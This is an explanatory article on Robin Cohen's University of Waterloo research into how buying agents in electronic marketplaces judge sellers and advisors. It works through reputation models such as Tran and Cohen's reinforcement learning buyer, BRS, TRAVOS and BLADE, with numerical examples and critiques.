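# Robin Cohen's research on trust and reputation in electronic marketplaces

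## The buying agent's problem and the research that addressed it

Robin Cohen is a professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo in Canada. From the early 2000s, she and her graduate students studied how a program that shops on someone's behalf can tell which sellers to trust. Researchers in artificial intelligence call software an agent if it acts for a user and makes some decisions without asking. Cohen's group studied electronic markets in which agents do both the buying and the selling, and designed algorithms that let a buying agent learn from its own purchases, from other buyers' reports, or from both.

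### Paying before seeing the goods

*A Learning Algorithm for Agents in Electronic Marketplaces* (Tran and Cohen, 2002) describes the market as a repeated auction. A buying agent announces a good it wants to buy, and selling agents answer with prices. The buying agent picks one seller, pays, and can examine the good's quality only after delivery.

If all sellers offered the same good, this order of events would hardly matter. Tran's (2004) doctoral thesis under Cohen's supervision, *Reputation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning Strategies for Economically-Motivated Agents in Electronic Market Environments*, began with that case. The buyer takes the lowest price, and competition pushes the price down to the sellers' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. When quality varies, however, the lowest price may not be the best choice. Suppose a buyer values a purchase at 2.5 times its quality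 minus its price, a formula from Tran and Cohen's worked example. A good of quality 5 at a price of 5 is then worth 7.5 to the buyer, while a good of quality 3 at a price of 3.5 is worth only 4. The buyer would do better with the more expensive good, but it can see only the prices when it chooses.

Tran called this market open, dynamic, uncertain and untrusted. "Open" means that agents come and go freely, so a buyer keeps meeting sellers with no record. "Dynamic" means that sellers change their prices and quality. Even honest sellers may do this. In Tran and Cohen's model, a seller that has won several auctions in a row may lower its quality to raise its profit. "Uncertain" refers to the hidden quality of the goods. "Untrusted" means that some sellers are dishonest. They can cheat, for example, by delivering decent goods for a while and poor ones afterwards.

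In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) described a real case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for US$135,805. Two of them had good feedback, earned by rating each other favourably and by making honest sales first. The buyer grew suspicious just before the purchase, and the sale fell through. Jøsang and Ismail also pointed out that traders can shed their past feedback by re-entering the market under a new name.

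In *Toward Secure Trust and Reputation Systems for Electronic Marketplaces*, Kerr (2007) suggested that dishonest sellers are a worse problem online than in ordinary shops, because online traders often cannot inspect goods or confirm identities before they commit. Electronic markets also tend to be very large, so the same two traders seldom deal with each other twice.

### Cohen and her students

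Cohen came to the subject in mid-career, having worked since the late 1970s on how computers can follow arguments in natural language. In the 1980s she also helped to found the study of user modelling, in which a program builds a model of its user. The profile *Robin Cohen*, by the Canadian computer science association CS-Can/Info-Can, places her among the pioneers of trust and reputation in multi-agent systems. Much of the work on electronic markets came through four students, whose degrees and dates are listed on the University of Waterloo's *Robin Cohen* page. Thomas Tran studied how a buyer learns from its own purchases, from the 2002 paper to a doctorate in 2003 (the thesis is dated 2004). Kevin Regan, who finished a master's degree in 2006, studied other buyers' ratings. *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change* (Regan, Poupart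 and Cohen, 2006) presented BLADE, a model that learns what each rater's ratings indicate about a seller. Jie Zhang studied which raters a buyer should believe, in a doctorate completed in 2009 and then in *A framework for trust modeling in multiagent electronic marketplaces with buying advisors* (Zhang and Cohen, 2013). Reid Kerr looked for ways to cheat the existing models, starting with the 2007 master's thesis, and completed a doctorate on collusion in 2013.

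### Direct experience and advisors

A buying agent has two sources of evidence about a seller. One is direct experience from its own purchases. The other is advisors, which are other buying agents that report ratings of the seller.

Tran and Cohen had buyers learn from direct experience alone, for practical reasons. A buyer that consults nobody doesn't have to wait for busy buyers, depend on a key buyer staying in service, or wonder whether the information it receives is reliable. But it learns slowly, because each observation requires a purchase and covers only one seller. In a market with 500 sellers, a buyer would have to make 500 purchases to get a single observation of each seller. If repeat dealings are as rare as Kerr suggested, many buyers never get much further than that.

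Advisors can supply the missing observations, but their ratings are hard to interpret. Regan and colleagues named three difficulties.

The first problem is subjectivity. An advisor may care about the condition of the goods while the buyer cares about on-time delivery. The advisor's honest rating of "satisfied" may then be of little use to the buyer, or even misleading.

Most of the literature concentrates on deception. Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen, in *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, described two common forms. In "ballot stuffing", advisors give a seller unfairly high ratings to promote it. In "bad-mouthing", they give a seller unfairly low ratings to help rival sellers drive it out of the market. An advisor can also flood the system with ratings in a short time, which gives one dishonest advisor as much influence as many advisors would have.

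Sellers and advisors can also change over time. A seller's service may improve or decline, so two advisors who bought from it at different times can disagree without either of them lying. An advisor that has been honest for months may begin to lie.

A buyer cannot tell these difficulties apart from a rating alone. When the rating does not match the buyer's own experience, the advisor may have different tastes, may be lying, or may have dealt with the seller when the seller's service was better. A model that treats every mismatch as a lie will reject honest advisors.

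### Learning from results

Tran and Cohen built their buyer on reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program improves its choices using the results of its own earlier actions. The buyer keeps an estimate of what a purchase from a given seller at a given price will be worth, and after each purchase it moves that estimate part of the way towards the result:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

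The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the buyer expected a value of 7.25, the purchase turned out to be worth 7.50, and α is 0.8. The gap is 0.25, so the new estimate is 7.25 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 7.45. If α were 0.2, the same purchase would raise the estimate only to 7.30.

The rule needs no stored history, because the current estimate already reflects past results, with older ones counting for less. At a learning rate of 0.8, the latest result makes up 80% of the estimate, the one before it 16%, and the one before that about 3%. With a high rate, the estimate adjusts quickly when a seller changes, but one unlucky delivery can also swing it. The buyer must also sometimes try other sellers, because it learns nothing about them if it always returns to its current favourite.

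### Counting good and bad outcomes

The models that use advisors mostly rest on probability theory. They suppose that each seller has some fixed but unknown chance *p* of delivering a satisfactory purchase, and they describe the buyer's uncertainty about *p* with a Beta distribution. This is a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that stands higher where *p* is more likely to lie. Before any purchases the curve is flat, because every value is equally plausible. Statisticians call this flat starting point a uniform prior. After *r* good and *s* bad outcomes the curve has a height proportional to *p*^r × (1 − *p*)^s, and the expected chance of a good outcome next time is

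(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

With 9 good outcomes and 1 bad one, this gives 10/12, or about 0.83. This is lower than the raw success rate of 0.90 because, with only ten purchases, the flat prior still pulls the result towards one half. With no purchases, the expected chance is 0.5. With 90 good outcomes and 10 bad ones, it is 91/102, or about 0.89, which is close to the raw rate.

The curve also shows how much the buyer should rely on that figure. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005), in *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, measured confidence as the share of the area under the curve within a chosen margin of the expected value. With a margin of 0.1, the buyer with 9 good purchases and 1 bad one has a confidence of about 0.67, and the buyer with 90 good and 10 bad has a confidence above 0.99.

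The Dirichlet distribution serves the same purpose when a purchase can have more than two outcomes. A buyer might distinguish deliveries that arrive on time, arrive late or never arrive. The buyer starts with a count of one for each outcome, adds its observations, and divides each count by the total. After 7 punctual deliveries, 2 late ones and 1 that never came, the expected probabilities are 8/13, 3/13 and 2/13. Regan and colleagues used Dirichlet distributions to model both sellers' behaviour and advisors' rating habits, since either can involve several levels.

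### How BRS and TRAVOS treat suspect ratings

Cohen's group compared its models with two others that also use the Beta distribution. Jøsang and Ismail published one of these, the Beta Reputation System (BRS), in 2002. It adds up a seller's good and bad ratings separately, then uses the formula above to turn the two totals into an expected chance. To account for changes in a seller's behavior, BRS can reduce the weight of old feedback by a constant factor each time new feedback arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a rating followed by ten newer ones counts about 35% as much as a new one.

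Simply adding up advisors' ratings lets liars distort the result. If three honest advisors each report 1 good and 9 bad purchases from a seller, the expected chance of a good purchase is 4/32, or 0.125. If one accomplice of the seller adds 100 good ratings, it rises to 104/132, or 0.79.

In 2004 Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added a filter to BRS. As Zhang and colleagues described it, BRS draws a Beta curve from each advisor's ratings and drops those ratings if the pooled estimate falls outside a plausible region of the curve, for example the region between the points that cut off the lowest 1% and the highest 1%. For an advisor who reports 7 good purchases and 1 bad, those points are roughly 0.46 and 0.98, so BRS would keep the advisor's ratings if the pooled estimate were 0.6 but drop them if it were 0.3.

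The filter relies on the majority being right. When most ratings are unfair, the honest advisors are the outliers, and BRS removes them. It also gives no special role to a buyer's own experience of an advisor, so a buyer gains nothing from having caught an advisor lying ten times.

TRAVOS, introduced by Teacy and colleagues in 2005, judges each advisor by its record with the individual buyer. The buyer first consults its own past purchases and asks for advice only if its confidence is below a set minimum. It then estimates how far to believe each advisor's answer and reduces the answer's weight accordingly. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) illustrates the method with five equal bands of opinion, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1.

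Suppose an advisor reports 8 good purchases and 2 bad ones from a seller. The expected chance of a good purchase is 9/12, or 0.75, which falls in the band from 0.6 to 0.8. The buyer looks up its own past purchases that followed an opinion of the seller from this advisor in the same band. If seven of ten such purchases turned out well, the buyer draws a Beta curve from those results and takes the share of its area inside the band, about 0.54, as the advisor's accuracy. If nine of the ten had turned out badly, the accuracy would have been below 0.001. An advisor with no record gets 0.2, because a flat curve has a fifth of its area in each of the five equal bands.

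In the second step, TRAVOS pulls the opinion towards the flat curve that represents knowing nothing. The adjusted expected chance is 0.5 + 0.54 × (0.75 − 0.5), or about 0.64, and the curve's spread widens in the same proportion. When converted back into counts, the ten reported purchases add about 2.1 good and 0.8 bad to the buyer's total. This works well against flooding, because a complete stranger who reports 1,000 good purchases and no bad ones adds only about 1.1 good and 0.4 bad.

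Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with BRS in a simulation with 20 advisors and 101 sellers, whose true chances of keeping a contract ranged from 0 to 1. The buyer had no direct experience of the sellers. Whenever some advisors lied, TRAVOS's average error was no higher than BRS's, and it fell as the buyer gained experience of the advisors, while BRS's error stayed the same. BRS did slightly better only when all 20 advisors were honest but imprecise and the buyer had dealt with each fewer than ten times. When all 20 lied, both systems did worse than a buyer who assumed a chance of 0.5 for every seller.

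The comparison suited TRAVOS in one respect, because the sellers never changed their behaviour and TRAVOS assumes they won't. Teacy and colleagues conceded that this assumption is often unsafe. TRAVOS also relies on the buyer having already checked an advisor's opinions against real purchases, which a newcomer has not done.

Regan and colleagues instead criticized both BRS and TRAVOS for wasting the information in a consistent liar's ratings, since the systems can only ignore such an advisor or give it less weight. The liars in that simulation reported the opposite of their experience, giving 0.9 to a seller they had found to be 0.1. A buyer who noticed the pattern could invert the ratings and learn as much from them as from an honest advisor's.

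## Judging sellers from the buyer's own purchases

Tran and Cohen's buying agent judges sellers from its own purchases, without the ratings from other buyers that BRS and TRAVOS use. For each seller, it keeps an estimate of what the seller's goods are worth and a reputation rating, and it updates both after every purchase. *Improving User Satisfaction in Agent-Based Electronic Marketplaces by Reputation Modelling* (Tran and Cohen, 2004) describes the algorithm and tests it in a simulated market.

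### Choosing a seller

A seller's reputation rating starts at 0 and stays between −1 and 1. Two thresholds divide the sellers into sets. In the simulation, a seller rated 0.5 or higher is reputable, and a seller rated −0.9 or lower is disreputable. The buyer treats sellers in between as undecided because it does not yet have enough information about them. Tran advised setting the lower threshold between −0.9 and −0.7. The buyer never returns to a disreputable seller, so it should not classify a seller as disreputable on little evidence.

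When the bids arrive, the buyer picks the reputable seller whose good has the highest estimated value at the price asked. If no reputable seller has bid, it chooses in the same way among the sellers it is undecided about. Sometimes it explores instead, picking at random from all sellers except the disreputable ones. Every purchase is exploratory at first, and the share of exploratory purchases then declines to a fixed minimum. Tran suggested a minimum of 5% to 10% where new sellers are rare and as much as 30% where they arrive often.

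After delivery, the buyer works out what the purchase was worth and uses the learning rule described earlier to update its estimate for that seller at that price. A bad delivery at a price of 45 therefore doesn't change the buyer's estimate for the same seller at a price of 44. The reputation rating covers all of a seller's prices, so the bad delivery still affects how the buyer judges the seller at other prices.

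The disreputable set was a late addition. *A Reputation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning Approach for Agents in Electronic Marketplaces* (Tran, 2002) and Tran and Cohen's workshop paper of the same year described buyers that kept only a set of reputable sellers. When Tran simulated a large market with such buyers, the dishonest sellers kept making money from them until the end of the simulation. The buyers avoided these sellers when choosing deliberately but kept picking them at random when exploring, however often they had been cheated. *Learning Algorithms for Software Agents in Uncertain and Untrusted Market Environments* (Tran and Cohen, 2003), a two-page summary, now included "untrusted" among the market conditions that the algorithms had to handle.

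### Updating the reputation rating

For each good, the buyer has a demanded value, which is the least it wants a purchase to be worth. The seller's rating rises if a purchase reaches this value and falls if it doesn't. An early version of the model instead compared each purchase with what the buyer expected from that seller. Tran dropped that test because a seller could become reputable by delivering equally poor goods every time.

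The size of the change depends on how far the purchase was above or below the demanded value:

new rating = old rating + factor × (1 − |old rating|)

For a satisfactory purchase, the factor is the surplus over the demanded value, divided by the range of possible values. Tran and Cohen called this the cooperation factor and gave it a small minimum, 0.005 in the simulation, so that a purchase worth exactly the demanded value still helps the seller a little. For an unsatisfactory purchase, the factor is the shortfall divided by the same range, made negative and multiplied by a penalty factor greater than 1 so that a reputation is harder to build than to lose.

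Tran and Cohen adapted this rule from one that Bin Yu and Munindar Singh published in 2000. Yu and Singh's factors were constants, so a seller lost as much reputation for a slightly disappointing good as for a worthless one.

### A worked example

In the simulation, a purchase is worth 3.5 times its quality minus its price, and the demanded value is 100. Quality and price both range from 1 to 49, so the worst possible purchase is worth −45.5 and the best 170.5, a range of 216. The penalty factor is 3.

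Suppose a new seller delivers a good of quality 45 at a price of 45. The purchase is worth 112.5 to the buyer, 12.5 more than the buyer demands. The cooperation factor is 12.5/216, or about 0.058, and the rating rises from 0 to 0.058. Each later sale of the same kind raises the rating by less, because the rule multiplies the factor by the gap between the current rating and 1. The twelfth sale brings the rating to about 0.51 and makes the seller reputable.

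The seller now charges 45 for a good of quality 1. The purchase is worth −41.5, a shortfall of 141.5, and the factor is −3 × 141.5/216, or about −1.97. The rating falls from 0.51 to about −0.45, so the buyer is again undecided about the seller. If the seller cheated a second time, the rating would fall below −1, and the buyer would set it to −0.9 and put the seller in the disreputable set permanently.

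The same multiplication that slows the rise of a seller's rating also makes its first drop smaller. The table shows how one such cheat affects sellers with different records, as calculated from the formulas.

| Good sales before the cheat | Rating before | Rating after | Set after the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.9 | Disreputable |
| 8 | 0.38 | −0.84 | Undecided |
| 12 | 0.51 | −0.45 | Undecided |
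| 30 | 0.83 | 0.50 | Reputable |

A buyer rules out a stranger the first time it cheats, but a seller with 30 good sales can cheat once and stay reputable. After 60 good sales, it could cheat twice in a row and remain in the reputable set. This fits poorly with the aim of making reputations easy to lose, since the rule is most lenient toward the sellers best placed to cheat.

The value estimate gives the buyer some protection. If the learning rate has fallen to 0.1, one cheat lowers the estimate for that seller at that price from 112.5 to 97.1, and the buyer will prefer any reputable rival with a higher estimate. But the seller can avoid this by asking a different price next time.

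Building a reputation is also slow for a seller that only just satisfies the buyer. A good of quality 40.95 sold at cost is worth about 102.4, and a seller offering it would need 63 sales to the same buyer to become reputable. That many sales may be realistic if the buyer is a firm that orders the same supplies every day, but much less so in the markets Kerr described, where repeat dealings are rare.

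### How sellers adapt

Tran and Cohen also gave sellers a learning algorithm. The seller estimates its expected profit from each buyer at each price and bids the price with the highest estimate, but never below its cost. If it loses the auction, its profit is zero and the estimate for that price falls. In Tran's example, a seller that expected a profit of 1.50 at a price of 4 loses the auction and, with a learning rate of 0.8, cuts the estimate to 0.30. Next time it will bid 3.75, where it expects 1.25. A seller can also change the quality of its goods, which Tran and Cohen set equal to production cost in the simulations. If a seller that has previously sold to a buyer then loses ten auctions in a row, it may spend 5% more on the good, and after ten wins in a row it may spend 5% less.

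### The simulation with 160 sellers

Tran and Cohen tested both algorithms in a market of 160 sellers and 120 buyers, with 5,000 auctions for each buyer. They divided the sellers into four groups of 40:

- Random-quality sellers drew the quality of each good from between 32 and 42.
- Dishonest sellers attracted buyers with goods of quality 45 and then delivered goods of quality 1.
- Fixed-quality sellers always offered 39.
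- Quality-improving sellers started at 39 and followed the selling algorithm.

Half the buyers used the full algorithm. The other half, the baseline, used reinforcement learning without reputation ratings. The average buyer in each half made these purchases:

| Seller group | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Random-quality | 937.0 | 622.2 |
| Dishonest | 650.2 | 160.0 |
| Fixed-quality | 1,196.0 | 790.3 |
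| Quality-improving | 2,216.8 | 3,427.5 |

Buyers that tracked reputation made 75% fewer purchases from dishonest sellers and 55% more from quality-improving sellers. The dishonest sellers earned nothing more from these buyers after about 2,700 auctions. In Tran's thesis, the average purchase was worth 102.01 with reputation ratings and 92.18 without.

The figure of 160.0 comes to exactly four purchases from each dishonest seller. Under the published formulas, a seller with such a short record is banned after cheating once, so the buyers presumably received three good deliveries from each and then a bad one.

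The baseline's 650.2 purchases from dishonest sellers are close to what random exploration alone would produce. The exploration rate started at 100% and shrank by 0.03% with each auction, reaching about 22% after 5,000. That gives roughly 2,590 random purchases, and a quarter of those, about 647, would have gone to dishonest sellers by chance. So the baseline buyers hardly ever chose a dishonest seller when they weren't exploring, because their value estimates were already enough to rule those sellers out. Against this kind of cheating, the reputation rating therefore helped mainly through the ban. A plain learner that explored less would also have bought from dishonest sellers less often, though it would have taken longer to find the good ones. Tran and Cohen did not test one in this market.

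The market's settings also favoured the quality-improving sellers. Even when sold at cost, a good needed a quality of at least 40 to give the buyer the value of 100 it demanded. The fixed-quality sellers, at 39, could offer at most 97.5, so they could never become reputable, however reliably they delivered. By the formulas, 66 purchases from one of them, even at cost, would put it in the disreputable set with the dishonest sellers. The random-quality sellers could reach 40 only about a fifth of the time, while a quality-improving seller passed it with its first 5% increase. Tran and Cohen acknowledged that it "should be obvious from the settings" which sellers a successful buyer should choose. The large gain in purchases from the quality-improving sellers therefore shows that the algorithm can find the intended sellers when the market has no satisfactory alternative.

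Tran's smaller simulations, with eight sellers and four buyers, are fairer in this respect. In one, four honest sellers offered fixed qualities of 38, 40, 42 and 44, and the other four sellers were dishonest. The demanded value was 102, which the two best honest sellers already met. Reputation ratings cut purchases from the dishonest sellers from about 329 to 16 and raised the average value of a purchase from 101.49 to 106.27. When Tran replaced the dishonest sellers with ones whose quality merely varied at random, and lowered the honest sellers' qualities somewhat, the ratings raised the average value by less, from 103.91 to 106.71.

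Tran also simulated a whole market of 60 sellers and 80 buyers, all using the proposed algorithms. Half the sellers could not raise their quality enough to provide the value buyers demanded. Tran assumed that sellers who could no longer sell would leave, and all 30 had gone after about 3,000 auctions. The value of purchases then climbed towards 110, the highest the remaining sellers could offer. The number of survivors was to be expected given those limits, but the simulation also shows that competition among them raised quality and lowered prices towards cost.

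### A limit on the loss from one seller

The simulated dishonest sellers followed a fixed pattern, but Tran also proved that, under certain conditions, the loss a cleverer seller can cause a buyer has an upper bound. This loss is the total shortfall below the demanded value, minus any surplus from the seller's good deliveries.

The proof first considers a seller that cheats and then behaves well until its rating has recovered. Suppose a seller with a rating of 0.6 delivers a good worth 80, which is 20 too little. Its rating drops to about 0.49. To get back to 0.6 with one sale, it must deliver a good worth about 147, and that surplus of 47 more than repays the buyer's loss of 20. Tran showed that the surplus exceeds the loss whenever the penalty factor is greater than

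1 / (1 − shortfall / range)

A buyer that sets its penalty factor high enough for the worst possible shortfall is "cautious" in Tran's terms. Against such a buyer, cheating and making amends costs the seller more than it takes. The most damaging seller is therefore one that never makes amends. It keeps delivering poor goods until its rating is just above the disreputation threshold and then cheats as badly as it can. Since every shortfall pushes the rating down, the total before the threshold is limited, and the last cheat adds at most the worst single shortfall. With *T* for the size of the disreputation threshold (0.9 in the simulation), the bound is

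*T* × (best value − demanded value) / (1 − *T*) + (demanded value − worst value)

With the simulation's settings, the limit on the loss is 0.9 × 70.5/0.1 + 145.5, or 780, but under the exact rating formula, a seller that starts with a rating of 0 and never satisfies the buyer can cause a loss of only about 308.

The buyers in the simulation did not quite meet the definition of cautious, because their penalty factor was 3 and the definition requires more than 3.06. The difference matters only for a nearly worthless good priced close to the maximum, and Tran considered an approximate value sufficient in practice.

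More seriously, the proof leaves out the minimum cooperation factor of 0.005. This factor lets a seller repair its rating by selling goods worth exactly the demanded value, which give the buyer no surplus. With the simulation's settings, a seller rated 0.83 could cheat, drop to 0.50, and return to 0.83 after about 220 such sales. It could repeat this indefinitely, taking 141.5 from the buyer each time. A buyer with better reputable sellers to choose from would probably stop dealing with it long before then, but that protection comes from competition, which the proof doesn't take into account.

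The bound also applies to each seller separately, so a buyer that meets 40 dishonest sellers can suffer 40 such losses. A seller that re-enters under a new name starts again from 0.

### Comparison with buyers that model sellers

Tran and Cohen regarded José Vidal and Edmund Durfee's 1996 work as the closest to their own. Vidal and Durfee's agents differ in how deeply they reason about one another. A level-0 agent learns only from the results of its own actions, a level-1 agent treats the others as level-0 agents, and so on. In *The Advantages of Designing Adaptive Business Agents Using Reputation Modeling* (2004), Tran and Cohen compared their buyer with the level-1 buyer, the deepest level that Vidal and Durfee thought a buyer would need. The level-1 buyer remembers the last 50 qualities it received from each seller, turns them into a probability distribution, and picks the seller with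 the highest expected value.

The market had 32 sellers and 40 buyers, and a purchase was worth 3 times its quality, minus its price. Eight sellers always offered a quality of 40, worth at most 80 to the buyer. Another eight started at 38 but could improve to 45, worth up to 90. The remaining 16 were dishonest or varied their quality at random. Over 100 runs of 5,000 auctions, the value of purchases by Tran and Cohen's buyer approached 90, while the level-1 buyer's levelled off at about 80. Tran and Cohen explained that the level-1 buyer tried the improved goods, but the earlier, poorer ones kept its average for those sellers too low. The level-1 buyer also needed more computing time because it had to consider every possible quality for every seller.

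Vidal and Durfee had designed their buyer for a market in which sellers do not change their quality or cheat, so this experiment was a hard test for it. Their buyer might have done better with a shorter memory. The experiment also had no buyers that used reinforcement learning without reputation ratings. Reinforcement learning already gives more weight to recent purchases, so it may account for much of the advantage on its own.

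## Using ratings from other buyers who may differ or lie

Tran and Cohen's buyer consults no advisors, but a buyer that does must decide what to do when their ratings don't match its own experience. BRS drops suspect ratings, and TRAVOS discounts them. In *Indirect Trust is Simple to Establish*, Parhizkar, Nikravan and Zilles listed reinterpretation as another option, in which the buyer learns how an advisor's ratings relate to its own experience and converts them accordingly.

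### Discounting or reinterpretation

In *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation*, Teacy, Luck and colleagues gave the example of an Amazon reviewer who consistently awards 3 stars where the buyer would award 5. Discounting this reviewer's ratings would waste information that the buyer could use by reading each 3 as a 5. But such reinterpretation works only if the reviewer is consistent. It also needs more evidence than discounting, because the buyer has to learn what each rating means and not just how often the reviewer is right.

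Cohen's group first tried both correcting ratings and discarding them. *Sharing Models of Sellers amongst Buying Agents in Electronic Marketplaces*, by Regan, Tran and Cohen, proposed a model in which the buyer compares an advisor's ratings with its own for sellers that both know, and then subtracts the average difference from the advisor's ratings of other sellers. Suppose two strict advisors rate sellers about 1 point too low on a scale from −1 to 1. If they give a new seller −0.6 and −0.7, the buyer corrects these ratings to 0.4 and 0.3. The buyer then ignores advisors with a poor record and drops any remaining outliers.

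Subtracting an advisor's average error corrects ratings that are always too strict or too generous, but not ratings that are the opposite of the advisor's experience. If an advisor gives −0.8 to a seller that deserves 0.8, and 0.8 to one that deserves −0.8, its average error is zero, so the buyer corrects nothing. BLADE can handle this case because it learns separately what an advisor reports after good and bad deliveries.

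### How BLADE learns what a rating means

A buyer using BLADE describes each purchase by one or more features, such as delivery time or the condition of the goods, and keeps Dirichlet counts of the values each feature has taken for each seller.

An advisor's evaluation function gives the probability of each rating for each kind of delivery. One advisor might report "satisfied" after 90% of punctual deliveries and 10% of late ones, while another does the reverse. The function is probabilistic because ratings can be noisy or depend on features that the buyer doesn't track. The buyer learns a separate function for each advisor, so advisors can use different rating scales.

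The learning has four steps:

1. The buyer purchases from some sellers and counts how they deliver.
2. It asks an advisor to rate the same sellers. Since the buyer already knows roughly how they behave, the ratings reveal the advisor's evaluation function.
3. It asks the advisor about an unfamiliar seller and works backwards from the ratings to the seller's likely features.
4. It calculates what a purchase from that seller would be worth, using its own preferences about those features.

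In Regan and colleagues' example, a buyer has received nine punctual deliveries and one late one from a seller. An advisor reports "unsatisfied" nine times and "satisfied" once about the same seller, so the buyer learns to associate "unsatisfied" with punctual delivery. The advisor then reports "satisfied" nine times and "unsatisfied" once about a new seller, and the buyer concludes that the new seller is usually late.

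We can work through the example with BLADE's formulas, starting from uniform priors and placing the odd rating last each time. After seeing this advisor's ratings of the known seller, the buyer expects the advisor to report "satisfied" after about 16% of punctual deliveries and 38% of late ones. The second figure is uncertain because the known seller was hardly ever late. Even so, the advisor's ratings of the new seller lower the buyer's estimate of that seller's chance of delivering on time from 0.5 to about 0.24.

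The advisor in this example may be lying, or it may care about the condition of the goods and have found that the slower seller packs them better. BLADE converts the advisor's ratings the same way in both cases, so it does not have to determine which is true.

### One update in numbers

Suppose the buyer has learned that an advisor reports "satisfied" with probability 0.2 when delivery is on time and 0.8 when it is late. The buyer knows nothing about a new seller, so it starts with a count of 1 for each outcome. The advisor now reports "satisfied".

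For each outcome, BLADE multiplies the probability of the rating given that outcome by the outcome's current expected chance. This gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for on time and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for late. BLADE divides each product by their sum to get weights of 0.2 and 0.8, then adds these to the counts. The on-time count becomes 1.2 and the late count 1.8, so the expected chance of on-time delivery falls from 0.5 to 1.2/3, or 0.4.

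Adding fractions to the counts is a shortcut. The exact result is a mixture of two curves, one with an extra on-time delivery and a weight of 0.2, and one with an extra late delivery and a weight of 0.8. The number of curves can double with each further rating, so BLADE merges them into a single Dirichlet distribution with averaged counts. Regan and colleagues wrote that the merged curve "is not really an approximation", because BLADE's calculations use only expected values and merging preserves them.

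That is true of the current estimate but not of later ones. How far the next rating moves an estimate depends on the spread of the curve, and merging changes the spread. The difference shows up at the second rating:

| | Exact mixture | Merged curve |
|---|---|---|
| Variance after one "satisfied" | 0.073 | 0.060 |
| Expected chance of on-time delivery after a second "satisfied" | 0.321 | 0.336 |

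The merged curve is too narrow, so the buyer responds too little to new ratings. After ten "satisfied" ratings in a row, the exact estimate would be 0.11 and BLADE's is 0.16. The buyer would still conclude from either estimate that the seller is usually late, so the reduction in computation may justify the lost information.

### Following sellers and advisors that change

To adapt to changes over time, BLADE scales down its counts by a constant factor after each observation, as BRS does. With a factor of 0.9, the counts never add up to more than about 10, so recent observations always have a noticeable effect. BLADE applies the same scaling to advisors' evaluation functions, in case an honest advisor begins to lie.

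BLADE also scales down the starting counts of 1, which normally keep estimates away from the extremes. After 20 punctual deliveries in a row, weighting them equally would put the expected chance of another at 0.95. With a factor of 0.9, BLADE puts it at 0.99, so forgetting makes the buyer more optimistic about the seller. Scaling only the observations and keeping the starting counts would give 0.91.

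### BLADE's experiments

Regan and colleagues compared BLADE with BRS and TRAVOS in a simulated market with 20 advisors. The buyer dealt directly with 11 sellers and knew another 11 only through the advisors. Within each group, the sellers' chances of satisfying a customer ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each advisor's opinion of a seller summarized 20 purchases. The buyer learned about the advisors from their opinions of the sellers it had dealt with, then estimated the other sellers' chances of satisfying a customer.

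Honest advisors reported what they had experienced, and deceptive ones reported the opposite. As the share of deceptive advisors rose from 0% to 100%, the average error of BRS and TRAVOS grew, while BLADE's stayed flat.

Perfect inversion is BLADE's best case, because inverted ratings are as informative as honest ones. A liar that gives every seller the same rating provides no information, and BLADE can only ignore it. The sellers also had just one feature, so the experiment did not test whether BLADE copes with honest advisors that care about different things, a problem Regan and colleagues had stressed.

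In another test, the unreliable advisors were noisy instead of deceptive. Regan and colleagues added random noise to the probabilities behind their ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.75, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. All three models made larger errors as the share of noisy advisors rose, and they performed about equally well.

In the last test, a seller had two features with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which changed to 0.9 and 0.1 halfway through a series of ratings. The buyer already knew the advisor's evaluation function. Over 50 runs, scaling down old counts made BLADE recover much faster after the change, but made its early estimates less stable.

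None of the experiments included an advisor that is honest about most sellers and lies for one accomplice. Regan and colleagues recognised that this is the most effective way to collude, because the buyer learns to rely on the advisor from its honest ratings. They argued that a buyer will normally consult many advisors about each seller, so one colluder has little effect. This is reasonable for a popular seller, but a new seller may have only a few raters, and several of them may be accomplices.

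BLADE also needs sellers that both the buyer and the advisor have dealt with. Large markets may have few of these, as Fang, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *A Subjectivity Alignment Approach for Effective Reputation Computation*. For newcomers, who have none, Regan and colleagues suggested informed starting beliefs about advisors, but left the method to future work.

### Private and public reputation

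Zhang and Cohen addressed the newcomer's problem with a central server that stores every buyer's ratings. Their model gives less weight to ratings from unreliable advisors instead of reinterpreting them. An advisor's private reputation measures how often its ratings agree with the buyer's own, and its public reputation measures how often they agree with those of the majority of buyers. Both use the Beta formula, counting agreements as good outcomes and disagreements as bad ones.

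The model compares ratings only if they fall within the same short time window, so it doesn't mistake a change in a seller's behaviour for a lie. It also uses only an advisor's latest rating of a seller in each window, which prevents flooding. An advisor's overall trust value is

trust = *w* × private reputation + (1 − *w*) × public reputation

The weight *w* grows with the number of ratings that the buyer can compare with its own, and it reaches 1 when that number is at least

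*N*min = −ln((1 − *η*) / 2) / (2*ε*²)

Here *ε* is the largest error the buyer will accept and *η* is the confidence it wants. In Zhang and Cohen's example, *ε* is 0.2 and *η* is 0.8, which gives a minimum of about 28.8. The buyer can compare only 15 ratings from each advisor, so *w* is 15/28.8, or 0.52. Five sellers, all honest, have received ratings of 1 (good) or 0 (bad) from three advisors:

| Advisor | Agreed with buyer | Private reputation | Agreed with majority | Public reputation | Trust |
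|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives 1 | 15 of 15 | 0.94 | 25 of 25 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Gives a mixture | 8 of 15 | 0.53 | 12 of 25 | 0.48 | 0.506 |
| Always gives 0 | 0 of 15 | 0.06 | 0 of 25 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The buyer keeps the most trusted advisors as its "neighbours" and consults only them. In the example it can keep only one, so it picks the advisor with a trust value of 0.95 and discards the one that always lies.

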